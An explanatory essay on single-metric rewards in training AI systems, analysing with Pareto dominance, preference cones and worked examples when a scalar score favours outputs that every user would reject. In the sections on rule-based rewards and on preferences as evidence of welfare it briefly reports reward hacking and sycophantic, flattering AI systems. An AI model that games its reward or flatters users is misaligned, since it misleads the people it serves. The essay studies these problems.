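# Single-metric rewards and outputs that every user would reject

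## Scores, attributes and exchange rates

A single-metric reward is a score that a program computes from one measurable quality of an AI system's output, such as its length, the share of readers who click on it, or whether its last line matches an answer key. Developers use such scores to train AI systems, which makes high-scoring outputs more common. But users usually care about several qualities, so the highest-scoring output can be one that every user would swap for another output the system could have produced, even though the users disagree about how much each quality matters.

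When a single-metric reward favours an output that every user would reject, switching to another output would suit everyone, so nobody has to decide whose wishes count for more. Someone does have to decide when users want opposite things, because any choice then pleases some of them at the expense of others. A similar problem can arise when the score pools many people's judgments instead of using a single measurement. The tools for analysing both cases come partly from machine learning and partly from welfare economics and voting theory.

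### How training uses a score

A scalar reward is a single number for each output, and training adjusts the system to make that number as large as possible. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces the idea with a thermostat. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches its heater on and off at random. Over many trials, it more often switches in the ways that earned more reward, until it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The resulting rule is the thermostat's policy. A language model's policy is its pattern of answers across all prompts.

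Language models work on the same principle, with text in place of a heater switch. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI describes one widely used procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a model that reasons at length before answering. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program scores each one. The procedure subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the other 12 score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes text like the correct answers more probable and text like the wrong answers less probable.

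This calculation uses only each answer's score, so a correct solution gets +1.73 whether it takes three lines or thirty rambling pages.

Most recipes also subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift from those of the model before this stage of training. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It preserves qualities of the original model that the score leaves out.

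### Learning the score from people's comparisons

For many tasks nobody can write down a program that recognises a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this by learning the score from people. Lambert lays the method out in three steps, following the recipe that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model in 2022:

1. Developers take a model that merely continues text and train it on examples of questions with good answers, so that it responds to instructions. About 10,000 examples sufficed for InstructGPT.
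2. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict a scalar reward for any answer. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts here.
3. The first model writes answers to further prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

The second step asks for comparisons because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. But comparisons are not numbers, and something has to turn the one into the other. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one output to another rises with the difference in their rewards, along an S-shaped logistic curve. In the form that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from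 Human Feedback* (2023) gives, with r for the reward,

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

If answer a has reward 2 and answer b has reward 1, the exponent is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or 0.73. A person who follows the model would pick a in about 73 of 100 comparisons. The figure is 50 with equal rewards and about 95 with a gap of 3. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73, because only the difference matters, so the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary.

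To fit a reward model, developers search for the rewards under which the formula makes people's actual choices most probable. Each comparison contributes a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked a and 1.31 if the person picked b. The fitting procedure adjusts the rewards to minimize the total loss over all comparisons.

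Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, that the standard formula treats everyone who supplies comparisons as having the same preferences. Lambert makes the related point that, at best, the method reduces many dimensions to one number. A reward learned from human judgment can therefore still fail in its own ways.

### Why designers settle for one attribute

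An attribute is a quality of an output that can vary in degree and that users may care about, such as thoroughness or brevity. Users care about several attributes, but designers have reasonable grounds for using a reward that measures only one.

Cost is the most obvious reason to use a rule as the reward. According to Lambert, good human preference data can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and collecting it involves writing detailed instructions and managing outside firms. A rule costs almost nothing to run. *Search-R1* (2025) trains language models to use a search engine while they reason, and rewards them based on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference answer. It avoids a learned reward model partly because retraining one would have added computation and complexity.

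A rule is also easier to audit. Anyone can rerun an exact-match test or count words and get the same result, whereas a reward model's score comes from a large neural network. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rules wherever a question permits them, because they resist manipulation. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that in large training runs, models tend to find outputs that score well with a neural reward model without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that work, warns that simple rewards for correct formatting may lead to reward hacking too. Even a check that nobody can cheat may cover only a small part of what users want. Liu and colleagues observe that automatic checks of correctness leave out helpfulness, safety, tone and style.

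DeepSeek-AI first trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on correctness plus a small rule about format. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reduced accuracy a little, but they kept it because people prefer readable text.

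Sometimes the attribute is a stand-in for a goal that is harder to measure. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at Meta that suggests new wordings for advertisements. Advertisers had already been testing several texts with the same picture and the same audience, so the researchers could pair the texts and mark the one with more clicks per view as preferred. They fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to these pairs and trained the language model against it. Advertisers ultimately want purchases, but the researchers used clicks because purchases are so rare that the data on them is very noisy.

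In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, those who had the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view, the chosen measure, than those who had a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. The trial's main metrics were clicks, views and the number of advertisements and variations that people created, so it is unclear whether purchases also rose. Jiang and colleagues also had to subtract a penalty for length, because the model tended to write overly long texts.

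The measured attribute is often length. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists rewards for hitting a target length and others for being brief without losing accuracy. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives striking evidence that such a crude score can be effective. The study replaced the learned reward model in three standard RLHF set-ups with a formula that depends only on how close an output's length is to a target, set above the original model's usual length. Language-model judges then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's.

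| Task | Wins with a learned reward | Wins with a length-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form question answering | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% |
| Conversation | 63% | 64% |

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may favour long answers, but that cannot fully explain the result. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the original model, the judges preferred it less often than the answers from length-only training, even though it was longer on two of the three tasks. The penalty for drifting from the original model also contributed to the result. Without it, answers from length-only training won 53%, 58% and 51% of comparisons. So a single attribute can be an effective training target, at least while something else protects the other qualities.

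### Outputs and users as lists of numbers

To see when a one-attribute score goes wrong, we can represent all of an output's attributes as a vector, a list with one number for each attribute. A user is represented by a vector of weights, which express how much that user cares about each attribute. The user's utility, meaning how good the output is for that user, is the sum of each attribute multiplied by its weight. Attributes the user dislikes have negative weights.

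Ordinary reward models already have this form. As Liu and colleagues explain, a typical reward model turns a prompt and its answer into a long vector of features (4,096 of them in the small model LLaMA 7B) and takes a weighted sum, using the same weights for everybody. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each user a separate weight vector over shared features. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) proposes the same structure. Each feature is then a criterion, and a user's weight on it represents how much that person values it.

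Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their method on artificial users who either liked or disliked each of 13 features, such as the length of an answer and its number of adverbs. The method had to work out both the features and their weights from comparisons alone. After ten comparisons from a new user, it predicted that user's other choices correctly about 70% of the time. Because the researchers built these users with weighted-sum preferences, the result shows that such weights can be recovered from a few choices, but not that real people's preferences have this form. In a further test, existing reward models trained on human judgments stood in for groups of real people. In most cases, the method matched or beat a reward that used the same weights for everyone.

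A user's choice between outputs depends on the ratio of their weights. The exchange rate between two attributes is how much of one a user would give up for one more unit of the other. Suppose a user puts weight 2 on thoroughness and weight 1 on brevity. Gaining one unit of thoroughness adds 2 to utility and losing two units of brevity subtracts 2, so the trade leaves the user equally well off. The exchange rate is therefore two units of brevity for one of thoroughness, which is the weight on thoroughness divided by the weight on brevity. Economists call this the marginal rate of substitution.

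Doubling both of a user's weights doubles every utility but doesn't change the exchange rate or the user's ranking of outputs. A utility of 20 for one person and 10 for another is therefore no reason to think the first is happier. Comparing utilities between people, unlike comparing one person's utilities for different outputs, requires a further assumption about scale.

Weighted sums simplify users' preferences by making the exchange rate constant. A user would then give up as much brevity for a little more thoroughness when the answer is already exhaustive as when it is barely a sketch. Real users probably tend to value each extra unit of a quality less when the answer already has more of it. Constant rates keep the arithmetic easy to follow, and later sections relax the assumption.

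### Three users and four answers

Ada, Ben and Cai use the same AI system. They care about two attributes of its answers, thoroughness (t) and brevity (b), each scored from 0 to 10, with higher scores better. Ada's weights on (t, b) are (2, 1), Ben's are (1, 1) and Cai's are (1, 2). So Ada would give up two units of brevity for one of thoroughness, Ben one unit, and Cai only half a unit.

The system can produce four answers to one question. P is exhaustive and very long, S is a single line, and Q and R are in between. Ada's utility for Q, for example, is 2 × 8 + 1 × 5 = 21.

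| Answer | Thoroughness | Brevity | Ada's utility | Ben's utility | Cai's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Q | 8 | 5 | 21 | 13 | 18 |
| R | 5 | 8 | 18 | 13 | 21 |
| S | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Ada likes Q best and Cai likes R best, while Ben likes the two equally, so neither would please everyone.

If the designer rewards thoroughness alone, the four answers score 10, 8, 5 and 0, and training that fully succeeds will produce P. Yet Ben prefers Q to P by 13 to 10, Cai by 18 to 10, and even Ada, who weighs thoroughness twice as heavily as brevity, by 21 to 20. P is therefore user-dominated, meaning that every user prefers some other available answer, but it is not attribute-dominated, since no other answer is as thorough. Ada's margin is narrow enough that she would still pick P in about 27 out of 100 comparisons if she chose according to the Bradley-Terry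 formula with these utilities as rewards.

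## What it means for every user to reject an output

Training on thoroughness alone produces answer P. Whether P looks like a mistake depends on whether we compare the answers by their attributes or by how much each user likes them.

### Dominance among attributes and among users

When engineers design for several goals at once, a standard step is to discard any option that another option dominates. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2025) illustrates this with cars. A BMW that costs €50,000 and reaches 210 km/h dominates a Lincoln limousine that costs €60,000 and reaches 130 km/h, so a buyer who cares only about price and speed can rule out the Lincoln. A VW Beetle that costs €3,000 and reaches 120 km/h stays on the list because it is the cheapest.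 An option that no other option dominates is called Pareto efficient.

If the criteria are attributes, all four answers are efficient, because any switch between them gains thoroughness and loses brevity or the reverse. Only Q and R are efficient if the criteria are the users' utilities, because every user prefers Q to P and R to the one-line answer S. The users' utilities for R and S are 18 versus 10, 13 versus 10, and 21 versus 20.

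When every user wants more of every attribute, an attribute-dominated answer is always user-dominated too. Suppose the system could also produce T, with thoroughness 7 and brevity 5. Q is just as brief and one unit more thorough, so switching from T to Q adds 2 to Ada's utility and 1 each to Ben's and Cai's. In general, a switch changes a user's utility by the weighted sum of the attribute changes. If the new answer attribute-dominates the old one, at least one attribute increases and none decreases, so with positive weights every user's utility rises. This holds even if exchange rates vary, as long as more of any attribute is always better for everyone. It can fail if someone dislikes an attribute. If Cai gave thoroughness a weight of −1, he would prefer T to Q.

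The reverse is false, and P is a counterexample. A designer who checks only that no other answer matches or beats the chosen one on every attribute would accept P.

### Worse than another answer, or worse than none

In another sense, a user rejects an answer when it is worth less to them than their fallback, such as searching the web or doing without. The table shows who would accept P and Q under different fallback values.

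| Fallback values for Ada, Ben and Cai | Who accepts P | Who accepts Q |
|---|---|---|
| 20.5, 11 and 12 | nobody | everyone |
| 9, 9 and 9 | everyone | everyone |
| 25, 25 and 25 | nobody | nobody |

P is user-dominated in all three rows because everyone prefers Q, whatever the fallbacks are. In the second row everyone would still accept P, so people may keep using a system that gives them all a worse answer than it could. In the third row everyone refuses Q, although no other answer would suit all three users better. So neither being dominated nor being refused implies the other.

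Ordinary comparison data cannot separate the two, since they show only which answer is better. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting people reject all the answers on offer. They fix the reward of rejecting everything at 0, so an answer with a positive reward is acceptable and one with a negative reward is not. The chance of choosing answer i is then

P(i) = exp(r(i)) / (1 + sum of exp(r(j)) over all the answers j).

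Suppose one pair of answers has rewards 2 and 1, and another has rewards −2 and −3. When people must choose one answer from a pair, the formula predicts the same split for both pairs, because the gap is 1 in each. But if they may reject both answers, it predicts that they will do so 9% of the time for the first pair and 84% for the second.

Rho and Lee tested the idea in a small experiment. They had a language model continue the openings of 1,000 film reviews, with the goal of a positive tone, and used a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. For each opening, they generated several continuations and kept the one with the highest predicted reward. Increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 32 raised average quality, but it also increased the number of unacceptable continuations that the reward model passed as acceptable, from 104 to 210. Requiring a higher score when there were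 more candidates cut that number to 63 and slightly lowered average quality.

Some datasets already record when annotators reject both responses. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human comparisons, may mark that neither response is valid. Their instructions reserve this label for egregious faults, so it misses answers that are merely not worth having. According to Rho and Lee, the previous version, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, dropped comparisons with this label before training.

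Voters seem to use the option to reject both answers readily when they have it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes in which people compared answers from two models. In 17.0% of these votes, the voter rated both answers as bad, and that share has been rising. But each vote records only one person's opinion of two answers, so the figure does not show how often every user would reject an answer, or whether the models could have given a better one.

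### Majorities, averages and minorities

An answer can be unpopular without being user-dominated. Suppose the system could produce only P and R. Ben and Cai would prefer R, but Ada would prefer P by 20 to 18. Switching from P to R would leave Ada worse off, so somebody would have to decide whether Ben and Cai's gain justifies her loss.

P also has the lower average utility, 13.3 against 17.3 for R, but that comparison depends on the scale of each person's utilities. Multiplying both of Ada's weights by ten leaves her preferences unchanged but gives P the higher average, 73.3 against 71.3 for R. Such rescaling cannot affect whether an answer is user-dominated, because that depends only on how each person ranks the answers.

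If most users enjoy a joke that demeans a few others, the answer containing it is not user-dominated, however much it hurts those few. A rule that acts only on unanimous preferences would therefore not protect them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn that when most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest choosing annotators from the people the harm would affect most, or in some cases giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

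Pareto efficiency also does not settle the choice between Q and R. Ada prefers Q by 21 to 18, Cai prefers R by the same margin, and Ben likes them equally. The total utility is the same for both outputs, at 52. The designer has to choose some other way, such as taking turns or letting each user set the length.

### Users who are indifferent or undecided

If Cai stopped using the system, only Ada and Ben would remain. Ada prefers Q to R, and Ben has no preference between them. Would R then be a mistake?

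*Spurious unanimity and the Pareto principle* (Mongin, 2005) sets out two versions of the principle in economics that unanimous preferences should count. Weak Pareto applies only when everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so it doesn't settle the choice between Q and R. Strong Pareto also applies when at least one person strictly prefers an option and everyone else finds it at least as good, so it favours Q. It treats two options as equally good when everyone is indifferent between them.

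The definition of user-dominated follows weak Pareto, so every user must prefer the other answer. This makes the label hard to dispute, since everyone would gain from the switch, but a single indifferent user is enough to stop an answer from qualifying. Among a million users, at least one will probably be indifferent between any two given answers. For a large public system, strong Pareto may be the more useful test, because an answer also fails it when a switch would help some people and leave nobody worse off.

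A user may be unable to rank two answers without liking them equally. They may find a warm, informal answer and a precise, technical one too different to compare, and a small improvement to either might not make them prefer it. Strong Pareto requires the better option to be at least as good for everyone, so it does not apply when a user cannot rank the two. Hedden points out in *Parity and Pareto* that many writers instead require only that the option be "not worse" for anyone, which includes these cases and leads to circular rankings.

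For example, suppose one user ranks only W above X and Y above Z, another ranks only X above Y and Z above W, and neither can compare any other pair. W is then better than X for the first user and not worse for the second, so the looser rule ranks W above X. By the same reasoning, it ranks X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above W. Every answer is now ranked below another, although neither user's own preferences are circular. A missing ranking should therefore not count as indifference.

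### Which people, which preferences, which answers

An output can also affect people who don't use the system. Ada, Ben and Cai might all prefer a full copy of a new short story to a summary of it, while the story's author would prefer the system to give the summary. The summary is therefore dominated if we count only the users' preferences, but not if we count those of everyone affected.

Counting more people can only shorten the list of dominated outputs, because each new person is one more who has to agree. Emmerich and Deutz make a similar point about criteria. When their car buyer also wants a long car, the eight-metre Lincoln becomes efficient. Counting the author still does not rule out the copy, because the users and the author disagree about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto in such cases, arguing that mutual respect requires taking their claims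 seriously. Because a veto is a right, it needs a justification beyond Pareto efficiency.

Preferences also change. Suppose that after working with a few answers, Ada decides that thoroughness deserves a weight of 3. P is now worth 30 to her and Q 29, so P is no longer user-dominated. If she changed her mind because she learned how much details matter in her job, her later preference seems the better one to use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that preferences can also drift or adapt to the available options, and then the later ones are no better informed than the earlier ones.

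*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of preference. Actual preferences are those people happen to have. Informed preferences are those they can form from accurate information and careful judgment, and ideal preferences are those they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. Anyone who claims that every user rejects an output should specify which kind they mean. Informed preferences seem the most useful here, since users may form actual preferences after only a glance at the output and nobody can observe ideal ones.

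Fumagalli also discusses a cautious way to infer preferences from choices, proposed by the economists Bernheim and Rangel. In their approach, one option is unambiguously better for a person only if that person never picks the other when both are available. This avoids inferring too much from choices that depend on how the options are presented, but it is so strict that even Ada's original preference for Q would fail the test, because under the Bradley-Terry formula she sometimes picks P over Q.

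Whether an answer is user-dominated also depends on which answers were available. A perfect answer, scoring 10 on both attributes, would be worth 30 to Ada, 20 to Ben and 30 to Cai. If it counted as available, all four real answers would be user-dominated, and we could learn nothing about the reward from the term. As Emmerich and Deutz stress, efficiency is relative to a set of options. If their buyer refuses silver cars, the BMW is excluded and the Lincoln becomes efficient. Likewise, if the system could not have produced Q, P would not be user-dominated, because Ada prefers P to both R and S. Users might still be unhappy with P, but giving them all something better would require a more capable system, not just a different reward.

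In practice, the set of available answers depends on how much computation the developer will use to look for them. It also depends on whether we judge one answer at a time or a whole policy, since a loss on one question can make possible a larger gain on another.

### Preferences as a measure of what is good for people

The main objection to this approach is that people do not always prefer what is good for them. Mongin gives the example of a smoker who prefers to keep smoking although quitting would be better on the whole. A change that everyone prefers may therefore leave everyone worse off. However, Mongin mainly criticizes unanimity that rests on conflicting reasons, such as conflicting beliefs or values.

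Evidence from AI systems partly supports the objection. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering AI system, a neutral one and a challenging one. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

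Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied user ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average where the transcripts suggested that users had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret, but above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they had not noticed. The ratings were voluntary, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply, but the pattern suggests that approval is a poor guide where an answer can mislead the person judging it.

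Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the choices collected for training are often not about anyone's welfare. An annotator who marks which answer follows the instructions better is applying a standard and may not want either answer. The researchers propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

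The best reply treats preferences as evidence of welfare. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) accept that welfare is not the same as getting what one prefers, but argue that preferences are still reliable signs of what is good for people who are pursuing their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them. Fumagalli defends a stronger view, that welfare consists of satisfying informed preferences, but the case against P does not depend on it. In *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Sarch (2015) argues that the evidential defence is not yet complete.

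How well the reply works depends on the attribute. People can usually tell whether an answer is too long for them, so a shared preference for Q over P is good evidence that Q serves them better. They are worse at noticing flattery or a confident mistake, and their agreement is weak evidence when they are all prone to the same error. In those cases a designer may have good reason to override even a unanimous preference, but that reason would have to rest on evidence about what benefits users, which a high thoroughness score does not provide.

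## When a one-attribute score picks an output that everyone rejects

Answer P scores highest for thoroughness, yet Ada, Ben and Cai all prefer Q. That could be due to the particular four answers in the example. To find out, we need a test that uses only the score and the users' weights and covers every set of answers a system might produce.

### Scores that can never cause the failure

User i has weights θ_i, the score has weights m, and replacing one answer with another changes the attributes by d. Utilities and scores are both weighted sums of the attributes, so the replacement changes user i's utility by θ_i·d and the score by m·d, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Replacing P with Q gives d = (−2, 5). Ada gains 2 × (−2) + 1 × 5 = 1, Ben gains 3 and Cai gains 8, but the thoroughness score, which has weights (1, 0), falls by 2.

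Whether such a change exists depends on the preference cone. This is the set of all weight vectors we get by multiplying each user's weights by a nonnegative number and adding the results. For example, Ada's weights plus Ben's are (3, 2), so the weights of the score 3t + 2b are in the cone.

Suppose m is in the cone and is not all zeros. Then m = λ_1θ_1 + … + λ_nθ_n, where no multiplier λ is negative and at least one is positive. It follows that

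m·d = λ_1(θ_1·d) + … + λ_n(θ_n·d).

Some scores are weighted sums of the users' utilities, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi concerns scores of this form. If every user prefers one answer to another, each user's utility is higher for the preferred answer, so its score is higher too. Users would therefore never all prefer another available answer to the highest-scoring one.

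A score that is simply Ada's utility can still violate strong Pareto, because two answers that she likes equally will tie, and training could settle on the one that Ben and Cai both like less. *MONISE* (Raimundo and Von Zuben, 2017) proves that the best option on a weighted sum of goals is efficient, assuming every weight is strictly positive. Here the goals are the users' utilities, so every user would need a positive weight.

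### Scores outside the cone

The converse comes from Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. Applied to this problem, it guarantees that exactly one of these statements is true:

- m is in the preference cone.
- There is a change d with θ_i·d ≥ 0 for every user and m·d < 0.

We can see why by picturing the cone as a wedge with its tip at the origin. If m points outside the wedge, a flat surface through the origin separates m from the wedge, and we can choose d perpendicular to that surface, pointing to the users' side.

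This is almost what we want, but "≥ 0" allows some users to be indifferent to the change. If all users want more of every attribute, we can fix that by adding a small amount ε to every attribute of the new answer. User i's utility then changes by θ_i·d plus ε times the sum of that user's weights, and this total is positive. The score changes by m·d plus ε times the sum of its own weights, which is still negative when ε is small enough because m·d is negative. Every user now strictly prefers the new answer, but it still scores lower than the old one.

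For example, suppose one user gives thoroughness, brevity and politeness weights of (1, 2, 3), another gives them weights of (3, 2, 1), and the score's weights are (2, 3, 2). Changing the attributes by (1, −2, 1) leaves both users exactly as well off and lowers the score by 2. Adding 0.1 to each attribute makes the change (1.1, −1.9, 1.1), so both users gain 0.6, but the score still falls by 1.3.

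The argument works as long as at least one change would please every user, even if users do not want more of everything. No such change exists if one user likes jokes exactly as much as another dislikes them and neither cares about anything else. In that case, no answer is user-dominated, so no score can cause the failure.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) state the same requirement in terms of directions in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. If all voters prefer a change in some direction, the reward must rise in that direction. Their voters are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each with its own weight vector. They consider weighted sums a more realistic model of a few principles than of a crowd of human raters.

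A score outside the cone fails on some menus but not all. The derivation proves that it fails on at least one possible pair of answers, but not that the system can produce such a pair.

### The test with two attributes

With two attributes, we only need to compare exchange rates. Here, a person's rate is how much thoroughness they would give up for one more unit of brevity, which is their weight on brevity divided by their weight on thoroughness. This is the inverse of the earlier rate, so Ada's is now 0.5, Ben's is 1 and Cai's is 2. The thoroughness score has a rate of 0 because its weight on brevity is 0.

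When we add users' weight vectors, the rate of the sum is a weighted average of their rates, so it lies between the lowest and the highest. Mixtures of Ada's and Cai's weights produce every rate in between. A score is therefore in the cone exactly when its rate is between 0.5 and 2.

| Score's exchange rate | Highest-scoring answer | Would every user swap it? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | P | Yes, for Q |
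| Between 0.4 and 1 | Q | No |
| Between 1 and 2.5 | R | No |
| Above 2.5 | S | Yes, for R |

The score has to include the missing attribute and give it enough weight. The score 3t + b rewards brevity at a rate of only 1/3, so P still beats Q by 30 to 29. A designer who adds a length penalty has to penalize length at least as heavily as the user who minds it least would.

The score 9t + 4b has a rate of 0.44, which is outside the users' range. That does no harm on this menu, because Q still beats P by 92 to 90. But if an answer at (9, 2.1) replaces Q, P wins by 90 to 89.4, even though all three users prefer the new answer to P. Ada prefers it by only 20.1 to 20.

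Even in the safe range, any rate other than exactly 1 gives a higher score to either Ada's favourite or Cai's. At exactly 1, Q and R tie, but such ties are rare in general. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-Objective Optimization*, prove that for almost every choice of positive weights, all the best-scoring options have the same value on every goal. So a designer who fixes the weights has usually also settled the disagreement between Ada and Cai, perhaps without noticing.

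With three or more attributes, checking the exchange rates pair by pair can miss a failure. In the politeness example, the score's rate for each pair of attributes lies between the two users' rates, but the score is outside the cone. Linear programming can run the full test by searching for non-negative multipliers that reproduce the score's weights.

It is often clear without calculation whether a single-metric reward is in the cone. Suppose no user has a negative weight and every user puts some weight on brevity. Then every nonzero vector in the cone also has a positive weight on brevity. A score for thoroughness alone puts no weight on brevity, so it is outside the cone, however little each user cares about brevity.

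### Why disagreement makes unanimous rejection rarer

A single score is more likely to pick an output that every user rejects when users want similar things than when they want different things.

Suppose all three users had Ben's weights. The cone would shrink to a single ray, and only scores with a rate of exactly 1 would be safe on every menu. The score 3t + 2b is safe for Ada, Ben and Cai, but it would not be safe for this group. If the system could produce only (10, 0) and (9, 1.2), the first would score higher, 30 to 29.4, although all three users would prefer the second by 10.2 to 10. In the original group, Ada prefers the first by 20 to 19.2, so the rejection is not unanimous.

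*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for a single true reward. It calls two rewards hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise one reward while lowering the other. When the available policies include a continuous range in every direction, two rewards can avoid this only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them is constant. So with only one user, a useful score has to be that user's utility, up to scale. With more users the test is easier to pass, because a switch counts against the score only if it benefits all of them.

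Opposite tastes can make a one-attribute score safe. Suppose the second attribute is formality, and two users have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). Adding them gives (2, 0), so a score for thoroughness alone is in the cone, even though both users care about formality as much as thoroughness. Any switch that pleases both of them must increase thoroughness. The score for thoroughness failed with Ada, Ben and Cai because it omits a concern they share, since all three want some brevity.

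Adding people has a similar effect, because each newcomer also has to agree. Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2016), in *Can we reach Pareto optimal outcomes using bottom-up approaches?*, give a formula, due to O'Neill, for the expected number of efficient options when every ranking is equally likely. With m options and n people, and C(m, i) for the number of ways to choose i of the m options, it is

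E = −Σ (−1)^i C(m, i) / i^(n−1), summed over i from 1 to m.

If tastes were random, an average of 1 out of four answers would be efficient with one user, 2.08 with two, 2.88 with three and 3.99 with ten. Ten users would therefore be enough to make almost every answer efficient.

Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues compared the formula, which assumes random preferences, with people's actual preferences over sushi, university courses, books, films, holidays, parties and conference plans, in groups of up to nine. The share of efficient options grew with the size of the group, but usually more slowly than the formula predicts. Only the conference plans behaved much like the random case. The researchers attribute the gap to shared tastes, such as the popularity of certain films.

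### When one person likes the output

Suppose a fourth user, Dana, cares only about thoroughness and has weights (1, 0). She gets 10 from P and 8 from Q, so P is no longer user-dominated. The thoroughness score equals her utility, so it is now in the cone and passes the test on every menu, although Ada, Ben and Cai are no better off than before.

In simulated elections, voters agree unanimously less often as their number grows. *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems* (2023) reports how often several voting rules violate a preference that all voters share. With three voters, plurality voting did so in 10.9% of elections with three options and 62.7% of those with six. With ten or more voters, every rule in the study did so less than 1% of the time. The rules were the same, but larger groups agreed unanimously on fewer pairs of options. An AI system could likewise pass a test for unanimous rejection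 simply because it has many users.

For large populations, a more useful measure is the largest share of users who prefer the same available alternative to the output. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) applies this idea to committees, calling a committee α-dominated if at least a share α of voters prefer the same candidate to it. User-dominated means α-dominated with α equal to 1. With Dana in the group, the shares are as follows:

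| Answer | Largest share preferring one alternative | Such an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3 of 4 | Q |
| Q | 1 of 4 | P or R |
| R | 2 of 4 | Q |
| S | 4 of 4 | R |

If there were a million users and only one Dana, the share for P would be 99.9999%, so the measure would hardly notice her.

It matters whether people prefer the same alternative. Dana prefers P to Q and Cai prefers R to Q, so half the group would like something other than Q, but no single switch would please more than a quarter of them. In a large group, few people get their favourite answer, so counting everyone who prefers some other output would make nearly every output look bad.

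The minimax rule from voting theory minimises this share. According to *On the reversal bias of the Minimax social choice correspondence* (2015), it selects the option whose greatest defeat in a head-to-head vote is smallest, which here is Q. The share can be high even for the best option. If three users rank three answers as X, Y, Z, then Y, Z, X, then Z, X, Y, every answer has an alternative that two-thirds of them prefer. With n options, there is always one for which the share is at most (n − 1)/n. That limit is three-quarters for four options but 99.9% for a thousand, so it is of little use when there are many options.

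A high share therefore doesn't show that the score is at fault. We should compare it with the lowest share for any answer on the menu. In the example, P's share is three-quarters and the lowest is Q's, at one-quarter. The measure also ignores how much each person gains or loses, including Dana's loss if Q replaces P.

### Short menus and attributes that rise together

The cone test covers every possible menu, but a real system's menu may not include the options that cause the failure. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the three rooms equally, but the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must clean each room completely or not at all, no switch can raise the reward while making the owner worse off, because the switch must add at least one counted room and can lose only the kitchen, which is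 worth the same. If the reward counts only the attic, the failure returns, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer those two rooms clean.

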